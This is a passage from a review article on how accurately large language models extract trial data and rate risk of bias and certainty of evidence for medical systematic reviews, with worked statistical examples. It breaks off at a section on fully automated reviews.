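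### Missing results

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025) report the largest count of omissions in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*. In April 2025 they gave 58 trials from six published meta-analyses to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, and compared the output with data that trained staff had extracted from scratch. Most of what the models extracted was correct, but their recall for statistical results was only 21% to 76%, depending on the model and the prompt. Of roughly 22,000 errors, 87.8% were missing fields and 10.3% were wrong values, such as a control group of 17 patients entered as 32.

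Li and colleagues tried three ways to improve on a general prompt. Prompts customised to each meta-analysis raised recall by 14.8% on average and lowered precision by 0.8%. Merging the answers of all three models raised recall by 5.9% and precision by 2.0%. Asking a model to review its own answers raised recall by only 1.8%.

The customised prompts worked best because they named the outcomes that each meta-analysis had used, such as bone density at the hip and spine, and the reference data contained only those outcomes. The general prompt asked for relevant outcomes without naming them. Much of its poor recall therefore reflects missing instructions about which outcomes to extract, which no human extractor would start work without. But even with customised prompts, recall for statistical results reached only about 76%.

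The paper proposes three tiers of automation. In the first, a model extracts basic facts about a study, with light checking. In the second, the model drafts judgements of study quality and a person reviews them. The third covers statistical results, and a person confirms every main estimate. The tiers depend more on how much harm an error would do than on how well the models performed, since recall for basic facts (about 72% to 85%) overlapped with recall for quality items (70% to 78%). A team that followed the tiers would still miss some patient characteristics, which can matter if the review compares, for example, older patients with younger ones.

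Omissions are most harmful when they favour one kind of result. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, posted in 2026, describes a blinded two-year programme that compared AI output with 51,352 data points from completed human reviews. Median accuracy was 100% (range 98% to 100%), but median completeness was 92% (range 85% to 98%). Completeness dropped in studies with many subgroups, a lot of data or non-significant findings.

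The last of these would bias a meta-analysis. Suppose ten equally weighted trials test a painkiller. Five find that it lowers pain by 4 points and five find no difference, so the pooled effect is 2 points. If the model misses two of the trials that found no difference, the effect rises to 2.5 points, even though every number in the table is correct. Experts supervised the AI throughout the programme, and the paper concludes that it is a strong aid but "not yet" an independent agent.

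### A standard error entered as a standard deviation

Trial reports often print a mean followed by a number in brackets, and explain only in a footnote whether that number is a standard deviation or a standard error. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients. None of the error counts above lists confusion between the two as a separate mistake, so it isn't clear how often models make it.

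A model that enters the standard error as the standard deviation can greatly exaggerate a treatment's effect. Suppose a trial has 100 people in each arm, a standard deviation of 10 in both, and a difference in mean pain of 2 points. The standardised difference, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation, is 2/10 = 0.2, a small effect. The standard error of each mean is 10/√100 = 1. If the model enters 1 as the standard deviation, the standardised difference becomes 2/1 = 2.0, larger than almost any real treatment achieves.

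When reviewers pool plain mean differences, the wrong entry gives the trial too much weight. The correct variance of the difference is 10²/100 + 10²/100 = 2, so the correct weight is 1/2. With the wrong entry, the variance is 1²/100 + 1²/100 = 0.02 and the weight is 50, 100 times the correct value. Among ten trials of this size, the affected one would then supply 92% of the pooled estimate instead of 10%. Random-effects models, which allow the true effect to differ between trials, would reduce this distortion but not remove it.

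### Values the paper doesn't give

Some trial reports leave out the standard deviation but give enough information to calculate it. If 100 patients have a mean score of 40 with a 95% confidence interval from 38 to 42, the standard deviation is √100 × (42 − 38)/3.92, or about 10.2. Reviewers routinely do this calculation, and a model can do it too. But if the model enters 10.2 as though the paper had stated it, a checker will search for a number that isn't there and can't tell whether the model calculated it or guessed.

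Arithmetic isn't the main difficulty for models. *Beyond human gold standards* compared people and models on extracting sample sizes from 1,020 abstracts, some of which gave only the size of each group. Accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for individual people and by 3 to 6 for the models when they had to add up the group sizes.

A greater risk is that a model fills in fields it should leave blank. A system built by Kataoka's team shows how this can happen and how a high test score can hide it. The team used 290 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, from which an earlier review had extracted data by hand. GPT-4o wrote the extraction instructions from the review's protocol and manual, then revised them by comparing its answers with the human ones for a few trials. The system then ran without human help.

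When the system requested all fields at once, its accuracy on the insomnia trials was 72.3%. On five newer trials of the same treatment, GPT-4o scored 61.6%, and OpenAI's later model o3 scored 75.3% with the same instructions. o3's accuracy was 81.7% on text, such as drug names and outcome definitions, and 74.2% on numbers. Some of the human answers came from writing to the trials' authors, so a model reading only the papers couldn't have got everything right.

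The team also tried the system on ten psoriasis trials from another study. GPT-4o was 84.4% accurate, better than on the insomnia trials. An older model, Claude 2, had reached 96.3% on the same psoriasis papers with a person entering the prompts. When the team instead asked GPT-4o for four fields at a time and asked again about every field that came back empty, its accuracy rose to 96.3%.

On the insomnia trials, the same change reduced accuracy from 72.3% to 54.9%, because specificity, here the share of absent values that the system correctly left blank, fell from 70.4% to 2.8%. The system filled in about 97% of the fields that should have been empty. The psoriasis set had few missing values, so this behaviour hardly lowered the score there. The 96.3% is a fair result for papers that report everything on the form, but many trial reports don't.

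### From single items to whole trials

The highest-profile result for unchecked extraction is again from otto-SR. OpenAI's o3-mini-high did the extraction, according to the project's website (otto-SR, 2025). The test covered 4,495 data points from 495 studies in seven reviews, and blinded adjudicators settled the reference answers by re-examining the original reviews' data. Cao reports that otto-SR was right on 93.1% of items and graduate-level researchers on 79.7%. The human error rate of about 20% is close to the 17% to 18% in the Data Abstraction Assistant trial, so the human result here, unlike those for screening, isn't surprisingly low.

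A meta-analysis needs complete sets of numbers, though. If each of the six numbers for a continuous outcome has a 93.1% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is 0.931⁶, or about 65%. At that rate, about eight of the 12 trials in the paracetamol review would have a fully correct set of pain scores. For the four numbers of a binary outcome, the chance is 75%. By the same calculation, the human group would get all six numbers for a continuous outcome right only 26% of the time.

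Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A model that reads the wrong table will get several numbers wrong at once, which concentrates the errors in fewer trials and leaves more sets fully correct. If all errors came in whole sets, 93% of the sets would be correct. But 93.1% is an average over every kind of item, and most other tests find outcome numbers harder to extract than the rest. The share of fully correct sets therefore can't be estimated closely from a published per-item score.

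Per-item scores also depend heavily on which items the form contains. Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, criticise a trial that reported 100% accuracy for OpenAI's o3. Its seven fields included the file name, the theme and the place of the study, but no effect size or denominator. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, four models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored 88.9% to 92.9% on simple categories across 91 papers, but only 2.7% to 15.5% on fields that required clinical judgement or information from several sections. Only exact matches counted as correct, so some of those failures were differences of format. Zabaleta and Lin found a similar decline with open models, which scored 0.97 on the year of publication and 0.37 on a paper's computational approach.

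Some results for outcome data are much better. *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation* reports 98.7% precision and 96.4% recall for outcomes, in a test with 117,889 data points in total. Even at that recall, a set of six items would be complete only 80% of the time if misses were independent. The papers, prompts and forms all differed from Li's, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between the two results comes from the model.

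### When a person checks the model's work

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic comparison so far of data extraction with and without AI. It was a study within reviews, run inside six real reviews while teams were doing them. One group used Claude to extract the data and a person to verify it, while another group worked without AI. Adjudicators compared the two groups' answers without knowing which method had produced them. The reviews used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now well out of date.

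| | Claude, then a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), the protocol for a similar test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials, defines a major error as one that would lead to wrong conclusions if nobody corrected it. In the study within reviews, the 63 studies had 9,341 items between them, or about 148 each, so a major error rate of 2.5% means that either method left around four major errors per study.

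The AI-assisted method was slightly more accurate than the human one and saved a median of 41 minutes per study, which is a good reason to use it instead. But its accuracy was measured after a person had corrected Claude's answers. The remaining errors were mostly omissions. This makes sense if the checker starts from the filled-in form, because they can compare each value on it with the paper, but to find a missing value they have to read the paper for things the form doesn't mention.

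The two methods gave different answers for 22.8% of items, but their error rates add up to only 20.0%, so both answers must have been acceptable for at least 2.8% of items. Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that judging agreement was partly subjective. This subjectivity makes the two-point difference in accuracy less certain than its narrow margin of error suggests.

When a model extracts the data, human checking takes most of the time. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet test, extraction took about 240 minutes per article by hand, 64.5 minutes with the model and human verification, and 4.5 minutes with the model alone. Dropping the check would save another hour per article, so teams with hundreds of studies have a strong incentive to drop it.

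### Choices that reduce errors

Detailed field definitions have the best evidence. For the paracetamol review, the reviewers could define "pain at two weeks" as the measurement closest to day 14, between days 10 and 18, from the intention-to-treat analysis. They could also provide separate fields for the standard deviation and the standard error, so that the model never has to enter one in place of the other.

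Kosuri and colleagues tested definitions by removing hints, rules and examples from each field and leaving only a description. The full version had a higher F1 in 40 of 51 comparisons, with a mean gain of 0.049 but a median gain of only 0.014. One difficult form, about diagnostic tests for oral cancer, accounts for much of the mean gain. Claude's F1 on it fell from 0.724 to 0.247 without the extra guidance. Excluding that form, the mean gain was 0.023, no larger than many of the differences between models. The paper's claim that definitions matter far more than the choice of model therefore holds mainly for hard fields. The team had also refined the definitions on papers from the same reviews it scored, so a new review might gain less. Still, writing a better definition takes little work, and Li's results with customised prompts also suggest that it helps.

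Allowing "not reported" as an answer gives the model an alternative to guessing. In *Beyond human gold standards*, 22 of the 1,020 abstracts gave no sample size. When at least three models labelled a sample size as missing, they were right more than 90% of the time, and they caught about 90% of the true cases. But models also use the label too often, and the *EviStreams* sample contained 63 false "not reported" answers. Asking again about every blank is a poor remedy, given what happened on the insomnia trials. A team could instead have a person check the blank fields for the main outcome, since a blank there may remove a whole trial from the meta-analysis.

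Many systems now require the model to quote the passage each value came from. *EviStreams* shows the quotation and page beside every value, which makes checking faster and helps to expose invented numbers. None of these studies measured whether asking for quotations makes the values more accurate. A genuine quotation can still be about the wrong result, as with the sentence about deaths in hospital. Quotations help more if they include the table's title and column headings, so that the checker can see the time point and patient group.

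As in screening, how much the model reads at once can affect accuracy. When Tan and D'Souza put all the papers from one field into a single prompt, Qwen3-VL's average F1 fell from 0.35 to 0.18 and GPT-5.2's from 0.28 to 0.24. Giving the model one paper at a time takes little extra work and avoids this loss. Running several models can expose mistakes in the reference data. In the troponin study, almost all the models disagreed with the original dataset at the same points, and the dataset turned out to be wrong there.

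Programmed range checks catch errors that make the numbers impossible or implausible. A short program can flag a group with more events than patients, arms that don't add up to the trial's total, or a confidence interval that doesn't contain its own estimate. It can also compare standard deviations across trials that use the same pain scale, which would expose the value of 1 among values near 10 in the example above. *meta-pipe* includes checks of this kind, but its developers haven't published a test of how many errors they catch, so the case for them rests on arithmetic. They can't detect a plausible number from the wrong time point, such as the 42 deaths among 178 stroke patients.

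## Judging risk of bias and certainty of evidence

A trial report usually gives the number of patients who dropped out but rarely shows whether their absence distorted the result, so a reviewer has to judge that from what the report contains. Medical reviewers make such judgements with RoB 2, Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials, and with GRADE.

### RoB 2 on one trial

RoB 2 consists of 22 signalling questions in five domains (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, *ROBOTO2*, 2025). The reviewer answers each question with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and a flowchart for each domain converts the answers into a rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". A trained reviewer needs at least half an hour per trial.

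Suppose a trial in the paracetamol review randomised 300 adults to paracetamol or an identical placebo and measured pain at two weeks. The reviewer rates the risk of bias for that result alone, because another result from the same trial could have a different risk.

| Domain | What the reviewer finds | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | A computer generated the sequence, but the report doesn't mention whether staff could foresee the next assignment | Some concerns |
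| Deviations from the intended treatment | Nobody could tell the tablets apart, and the analysis kept all patients in their original groups | Low |
| Missing outcome data | 52 patients have no pain score, and the report gives no reasons | Some concerns or high |
| Measurement of the outcome | Patients rated their own pain without knowing which tablets they took | Low |
| Selection of the reported result | The trial's registry entry named pain at two weeks in advance | Low |

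The rating for missing data depends on a guess about whether pain made people leave the trial. Some scores are missing, no extra analysis shows that the missing scores are harmless, and pain could have made people leave. If 40 of the 52 people who left were in the placebo group, a reviewer might suspect that they left because they were still in pain and answer "probably yes", which leads to a rating of high risk. If the losses were similar in both groups, "probably no" would be reasonable and would lead to a rating of "some concerns".

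The overall rating is low risk only if all five domains are low risk, and a single high-risk domain makes it high. Several domains with some concerns can also make it high if the reviewer thinks that together they substantially lower confidence in the result. This trial is therefore rated as either some concerns or high risk, depending mostly on why 52 people left.

Reviewers assess non-randomised studies with a related tool, ROBINS-I. They compare each study with an ideal trial of the same question and also judge confounding, meaning differences between the groups that affect the outcome. A paper can't list every unmeasured confounder, so ROBINS-I requires even more judgement about missing information.

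### From single trials to GRADE

Reviewers use GRADE to rate the certainty of all the evidence on one outcome. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and reviewers can lower the rating for any of five reasons: risk of bias in the trials, inconsistent results, indirect evidence (such as trials in younger patients than the guideline covers), imprecision, and signs that unfavourable results went unpublished. Evidence from non-randomised studies usually starts at low certainty.

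Suppose the 12 paracetamol trials together show a pain reduction of 3 points on a 100-point scale, with a confidence interval from 1 to 5. If the trials with the most weight are at high risk of bias, the team might lower certainty from high to moderate. If patients would care only about a reduction of at least 4 points, the interval includes both worthwhile and trivial effects, and the team might lower it again, to low. Someone has to set the 4-point threshold by judging what matters to patients, because the trials don't provide it.

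People make mistakes with GRADE too. *Misusing I2 for inconsistency, overlooking OIS for imprecision* (Eachempati, 2026) lists relying too heavily on I² (a statistic for how much results vary beyond chance), failing to consider whether the total sample is big enough, and treating each domain as a yes-or-no decision. Concerns vary by degree, so two borderline problems may together justify lowering the rating once, even if neither would alone.

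Errors in judging risk of bias also carry over into GRADE. A rater who finds high risk in a third of trials would flag four of the 12 paracetamol trials, while one who finds it in an eighth would flag one or two. That difference could change the certainty rating of the whole result by one level.

### Kappa and AC

Two raters who call nearly every trial low risk will agree most of the time even if neither can recognise a biased trial. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC both try to correct for this with the same formula,

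(*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. They differ in how they estimate chance.

Suppose two raters label the same 100 trials low or high. Both choose low for 90, and they disagree on the other ten, with each rater choosing high for five. Raw agreement is 90%, and each rater has used "low" 95 times. Kappa's chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random in those proportions. Here it is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. For AC1, the basic version of Gwet's coefficient, *p*ₑ with two categories is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095), or about 0.89.

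Kappa can be very low even when raw agreement is high. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox, and some researchers prefer AC1 because of it. But in this example no trial got a "high" from both raters, and kappa correctly reflects their failure to agree on which trials are high-risk. AC1 is also correct, because it reflects that they would probably give the same label to a trial picked at random. Whichever coefficient is reported, a reader who wants to know whether a model finds biased trials also needs its sensitivity for high risk.

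AC2 is a version for ordered categories that gives partial credit when ratings are close but not identical. For example, on a four-level scale, *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026) gave 0.83 of a point to ratings one level apart and 0.50 to ratings two levels apart. Correcting for chance never raises the figure, so none of these coefficients can be higher than the observed agreement, including any partial credit.

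### How models have scored

Early results were encouraging. *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2024) reported accuracy above 84.5% for two models on 30 trials. The test used a modified version of RoB 1, Cochrane's older risk-of-bias tool, and the only possible answers were "low" and "high".

*Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 2 on the full RoB 2 in February 2024, using 100 trials from 78 Cochrane reviews. Claude 2 gave the same overall rating as the Cochrane reviewers for 41% of trials, with a kappa of 0.22. Other early tests had similar results. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* lists overall kappas of 0.16 for GPT-4 on 157 trials, 0.24 for GPT-4o on 100 trials, and 0.43 for GPT-4o on 61 trials in newborns.

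Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, tested the February 2025 version of GPT-4o on 75 trials. It agreed with Cochrane reviewers on 50.7% of overall ratings, with a kappa of 0.215. All the reviews had used RoB 1. The model saw only each paper's methods section, so it had little information about issues such as dropout. Agreement was 78.7% on randomisation, which methods sections normally describe. The errors in overall ratings mostly understated the risk of bias, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Of 53 trials that the reviewers had rated high risk, GPT-4o rated 28 high, 13 unclear and 12 low.

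*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of four models, run between March and May 2025. The RoB 2 part used 100 trials from meta-analyses in leading medical journals, with the published ratings as the reference standard. The counts in the table are calculated from the study's reported rates, which imply 20 high-risk trials and 80 others.

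| Model | Kappa | AC2 | High-risk trials found (of 20) | Other trials rated high (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 11 | 18 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 10 | 16 |
| Grok 3 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini has the best score on both coefficients but found one high-risk trial out of 20. The higher a model's AC2, the fewer high-risk trials it found, so a team that chose its model by AC2 would get the one most likely to miss a badly biased trial.

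The models often lacked the trial's protocol, which reviewers need to judge selective reporting. To see how much this mattered, Nyrhi and colleagues inserted the published rating for that domain wherever the protocol was missing. The overall kappa stayed at about 0.05 for o3 and reached only 0.19 for DeepSeek, so missing protocols were not the main cause of disagreement.

### Three sets of ratings for the same trials

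*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared o3's ratings with those published in the original reviews and those of a three-person panel. The sample was 50 randomly selected trials, each from a different meta-analysis. The panel rated the trials without seeing the published ratings and settled differences by discussion, and o3 rated the same papers in April and May 2025. Across the five domains and the overall rating, o3's median kappa was 0.33 with the panel and 0.14 with the published ratings.

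o3 was the strictest rater. It rated 17 trials high risk, compared with 11 for the panel and six for the original authors. Measured against the panel, its sensitivity for high-risk trials was 0.46 and its specificity was 0.69.

Across the 50 trials, human raters in the published reviews identified only five of the 11 that the panel judged high-risk, the same number as o3. But they had just one false alarm, a trial they rated high-risk and the panel did not, while o3 had 12.

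In the domain on deviations from the intended treatment, the panel rated four trials at high risk of bias, and o3 rated three different ones at high risk. Kappa for that domain was 0.03. Yet AC2 for pairs of raters was at least 0.56 in every domain, because most ratings were low risk.

Strictness varies by model. Unlike o3, Claude 2 tended to be too lenient. In 16 of its 18 most serious disagreements with Cochrane reviewers on single domains, the reviewers rated the risk of bias high and Claude 2 rated it low. A correction that works for one model, such as treating its "high" as "some concerns", could therefore make another model's ratings less accurate.

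### Finding the evidence and judging it

Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, examined why a model and Cochrane reviewers disagree. In early 2025, they ran o3-mini-high twice on 29 trials. In 55 of the 74 disagreements about risk-of-bias domains (74%), the model had found the same facts as the reviewers but reached a different judgment. The other 19 came from differences in the facts they had found.

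With "some concerns" and "high" merged into one category, the model's accuracy was 73.1% of domain ratings in one run and 75.9% in the other. Those figures are better than most, but lower than the 78.6% it would have scored by rating every domain "low", because Cochrane reviewers had rated 114 of the 145 domains "low".

Giving a model the right passage doesn't solve the problem either. When Chintalapati and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet only the paragraphs that human annotators had marked as evidence, its F1 on the signalling questions was 0.66, compared with 0.71 when it had the whole paper. The annotators hadn't marked every relevant passage, which may explain part of the difference.

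*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the part of the study that used RoB 1, models often gave the wrong rating even when they quoted nearly the same evidence as human reviewers. The error rate in these cases ranged from 18.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 40.1% for the worst of the ten models.

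The other part measured whether the models follow RoB 2's rules, using 626 assessments from 201 trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 98.9% of conditional questions correctly, answering when a question applied and skipping it when it didn't. But its entire chain of answers and ratings was consistent in only 45.1% of assessments. Huang and colleagues attribute this to errors compounding across steps. Most of the inconsistency comes from one domain, deviations from the intended treatment, where Gemini's rating matched the one its own answers implied only 58.5% of the time, compared with 88% to 99% in the other four.

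A program can easily fix this kind of inconsistency by applying the flowcharts to the model's answers, which raised accuracy by between 2% and 24%, depending on the model. The rule for the overall rating causes little trouble. Claude 2 clearly broke it in two of 100 trials, and in Gandhi's data o3's overall ratings are consistent with it in all 50. Answering the signalling questions is harder, and a program can't do that from the flowchart.

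### Why otto-SR scored 0.98

In contrast to these results, Cao reports an AC2 of 0.98 for otto-SR on RoB 2. The AC2 was 0.95 on the Newcastle-Ottawa scale, a checklist for observational studies, and 0.74 on QUADAS-2, a tool for studies of diagnostic tests. This phase of the otto-SR study covered 345 studies from 12 reviews and, unlike the screening and extraction phases, had no human comparison group.

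The choice of statistic can't explain all of the gap, because a large difference remains when AC2 is used for both. o3's overall AC2 with Gandhi's panel was 0.33. Since AC2 can't be higher than the weighted agreement it is calculated from, otto-SR must have agreed with its reference standard about 98% of the time or more, counting partial credit for near misses. If a near miss earned two thirds of a point, as it does with ordinal weights on a three-level scale, at most about 6% of those ratings can have differed, compared with 54% of overall ratings between o3 and Gandhi's panel.

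A value of 0.98 could still be less impressive if nearly all the trials had the same rating. If the reference standard rated 98 of 100 trials low and a model rated all 100 low, AC1 would be 0.98 and kappa would be 0. Overall RoB 2 ratings are rarely so uneven. Of the 521 children's trials in the *ROBOTO2* dataset, only 64 were at low risk overall. Ratings for a single domain can be more uneven, and 450 of the same trials were at low risk for missing data. In Gandhi's study, AC2 across all three sets of ratings was 0.64 to 0.79 for the domains but 0.30 for the overall rating. A coefficient calculated from domain ratings can therefore look far better than one calculated from the overall rating, which is the one readers use.

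The reference standard is another possible explanation. As in the extraction phase, blinded adjudicators settled it, which could raise a model's score by removing human errors from the reference. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, switching the reference from Cochrane reviews to the study's own reviewers raised the measured accuracy of the same model ratings from 57.5% to 65% overall, and from 73.8% to 93.8% for selective reporting.

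But adjudicators would have to change many ratings to explain the 0.98. In Gandhi's study, o3 agreed with the original authors on 36% of overall ratings. Raising that to 94% would require adjudicators to side with the model in nine out of ten disagreements. When Eisele-Metzger's team re-examined the 18 most serious disagreements between Claude 2 and Cochrane reviewers, they sided with Cochrane in six, preferred "some concerns" in the other 12, and never sided with Claude. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the team reports no blinding for this step and Claude 2 was a weaker model than o3.

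A better model is also an unlikely explanation. otto-SR used GPT-4.1 and o3-mini-high for screening and extraction. Both are from the same period as o3, and o3-mini-high did worse in Lai's test than rating everything low. Prompts have made little difference where researchers have compared them. Three prompts for Claude 2 gave overall agreement of 41%, 42% and 47%, and switching to Claude 3 Opus gave 45%. But these prompts restated general guidance, and a workflow that also spelled out each review's own conventions might do much better.

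Several of these factors together might produce a figure near 0.98, but there is no direct evidence that they did. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the tool had not been publicly released as of 2026, so outside teams can't run it on trials they choose. Until someone independently gets a similar result, the figure is a weak basis for leaving RoB 2 ratings unchecked.

### When experts disagree with one another

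Experienced reviewers often disagree when they apply RoB 2, which is a problem for all the agreement studies. Sahu (2026) raised it in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, a response to the Claude 2 test. In research by Minozzi's group, four raters independently assessed 70 trials and reached an overall kappa of just 0.16. A model that scores 0.16 against a published rating may therefore be no worse than another expert, but it may also be much worse, because two raters can have the same kappa with a third while making quite different mistakes.

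Low agreement can mean that the model judges badly, that the tool is too vague to produce one answer, or that the reference ratings are wrong, and there is some evidence for each.

If the tool causes the disagreement, people and models should both agree more when they use a clearer one. Nyrhi and colleagues ran the same models on 100 other trials with RoB 1, and kappa rose from 0.06–0.13 to 0.27–0.39. The trials and the human reviewers were different too, so the tool may not explain the whole increase. *Can AI assess literature like experts?* compared GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 with human reviewers on four appraisal tools and found the closest agreement on those with well-defined criteria.

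Vidor and colleagues tried ROBUST-RCT, a simpler tool from 2025 with six core items. Their three human raters had a kappa of 0.49 before discussion. Agreement with the humans' consensus, measured by AC2, was 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.65 for Qwen3, 0.60 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.46 for DeepSeek-R1. The test covered only nine trials, and the human raters were medical students. The published table is also inconsistent, because its figures for observed and expected agreement would give coefficients of 0.71 to 0.79. The results are a reason to run a larger test, but they are not yet evidence that a simpler tool makes models reliable.

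Some of the apparent vagueness in RoB 2 comes from reviewers not having agreed on how to apply it. In a second study, Minozzi's raters had a kappa of −0.15 in a practice round. They then wrote instructions for handling typical cases in that topic, and kappa rose to 0.42. Gandhi's three panel members, who worked as one team, had an overall kappa of 0.56 with each other before discussion, but their consensus had a kappa of only 0.36 with the original authors. Like Minozzi's raters in the practice round, a model that has only Cochrane's general guidance lacks instructions for the typical cases in a topic.

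Reference ratings also contain mistakes. Lai and colleagues found a typographical error in one Cochrane assessment that affected three domains. In the domain for deviations from the intended treatment, correcting it raised the model's accuracy from 69.0% to 72.4% in one run and lowered it from 82.8% to 79.3% in the other, where the model's rating had matched the error. In Gandhi's data, the original authors rated one trial high risk in one domain but low risk overall, which RoB 2 doesn't allow. Errors like these lower scores a little, but they are too rare to explain kappas near 0.1.

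The best evidence about the models comes from cases where people agree. In a test of ROBINS-I published in 2026, Wang, Murad and Rajjo used 171 non-randomised studies that two human teams had assessed independently. They kept only the ratings on which both teams agreed and left out any study that a model had rated differently in two runs. Even under these favourable conditions, Gemini matched the human overall rating in 40.0% of studies and GPT in 23.0%. Claude was very consistent between runs (79.5% to 98.0% agreement, depending on the domain) but matched the human ratings poorly.

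Some of the published coefficients in that study are hard to interpret. Gemini has 40.0% overall agreement but an AC1 of 0.672, and an ordinary AC1 can't be higher than the raw agreement. The reported value may be a weighted coefficient that gives credit for near misses. The raw percentages alone show that human disagreement isn't the whole problem, though two teams that agree may share a mistaken convention.

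*A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger reference standard with RoB 1. Two reviewers with more than ten years' experience of teaching evidence-based medicine agreed on the criteria beforehand and gave the same rating in 149 of 161 cases (93%). They discussed the other 12 and called in a senior expert where necessary. TRoB-1, a small open model trained on 4,321 earlier ratings, matched the final standard in 73% to 74% of cases, compared with 52% to 60% for the same model without the training and 68% for rating every case low risk.

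TRoB-1, a specially trained model, fell well short of the experts, even though the tool was clear and the experts largely agreed with each other. The model is small, at 9 billion parameters, and a frontier model might do better. The study also excluded selective reporting, one of the harder domains. When two clinicians checked TRoB-1's output, accuracy rose to 82.0% for one and 84.5% for the other. Neither changed a right answer to a wrong one, but the first corrected only 13 of 42 errors and the second 18 of 43.

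Comparing repeat runs of a model is also useful, because it doesn't require anyone else's ratings. In Nyrhi's study, repeat runs of the same model had kappas of 0.34 to 0.52 on RoB 2, so the result can depend on which run is used, as in screening. But consistency doesn't prove accuracy: Claude 2 gave the same overall and domain ratings in all three runs for 68 of 100 trials, and it agreed with Cochrane reviewers about as often on those as on the other 32.

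For ROBINS-I, much of the low agreement comes from the models. TRoB-1 suggests the same for RoB 1, but only for a small model. For RoB 2, the published tests can't separate the models' errors from disagreement among reviewers, because nearly all use ratings from a single human team. Separating them would require trials that several trained teams had rated the same way, and a model given the same written conventions as those teams.

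A model's risk-of-bias ratings can also be checked without relying on human ratings. Rose and colleagues note that trials with inadequate randomisation tend to exaggerate treatment effects. If the trials a model rates high risk show larger effects than similar trials it rates low, its ratings probably reflect real bias. None of these studies used this check.

Nyrhi's, Gandhi's, Lai's and Vidor's papers all came out in 2026 but tested models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their results may not apply to newer models. Huang and colleagues used later models, but their RoB 2 results measure whether a model's ratings follow from its own answers, not whether those answers are right.

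### Tests of certainty ratings

There is much less evidence on GRADE. *MetaRigor* reports 80.20% agreement on certainty domains, but most studies of models and GRADE ratings don't cover the full procedure.

The largest recent test, reported in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026), covers evidence grades more broadly. Tayebi Arasteh collected clinical claims from six public sources, placed 20,611 of them on a four-level scale of evidence strength, and tested 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. When asked for a grade, the models did no better than chance.

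Tayebi Arasteh also trained a simple linear estimator to predict the grade from each model's internal activity. It worked moderately well, with a median score of 71.8 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, and beat the models' stated grades by 25 to 27 percentage points. The models' internal activity therefore contained some information about evidence strength that their answers didn't reflect. Part of that information came from the wording of the claims, since claims with strong evidence tend to be worded differently from those with weak evidence.

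This result is a reason not to trust a model's answer when you ask it how good the evidence for a claim is. It is less informative about how well a model would apply GRADE in a systematic review, where it would be given the trial results, the risk-of-bias ratings and the confidence interval. Stronger commercial models might also give better grades.

The GRADE Working Group, which maintains the method, is building its own tool, GRADErater, to automate ratings of certainty in the effects of treatments (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026, *AI-enabled GRADE*). In a statement published by the EBHC Conference, researchers behind Core GRADE, a streamlined version of the method, accept that models can help with technical tasks but argue that models can't yet replace deliberation about the particular context.

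The five GRADE domains probably differ in how well they suit automation. Once a panel has set a threshold, a program can reliably check whether a confidence interval crosses it. Judging whether trials in 40-year-olds apply to 75-year-olds takes clinical knowledge, and judging whether unpublished trials exist means reasoning about evidence that reviewers haven't seen. A single agreement score for GRADE would combine these tasks, so a model could score well mainly by getting the threshold checks right.

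## Running a whole review without human checks

Tests of single steps usually give the model a correct starting point, such as the papers a published review included. In a fully automated review, each stage works with whatever the previous stage produced.

### How an early error travels

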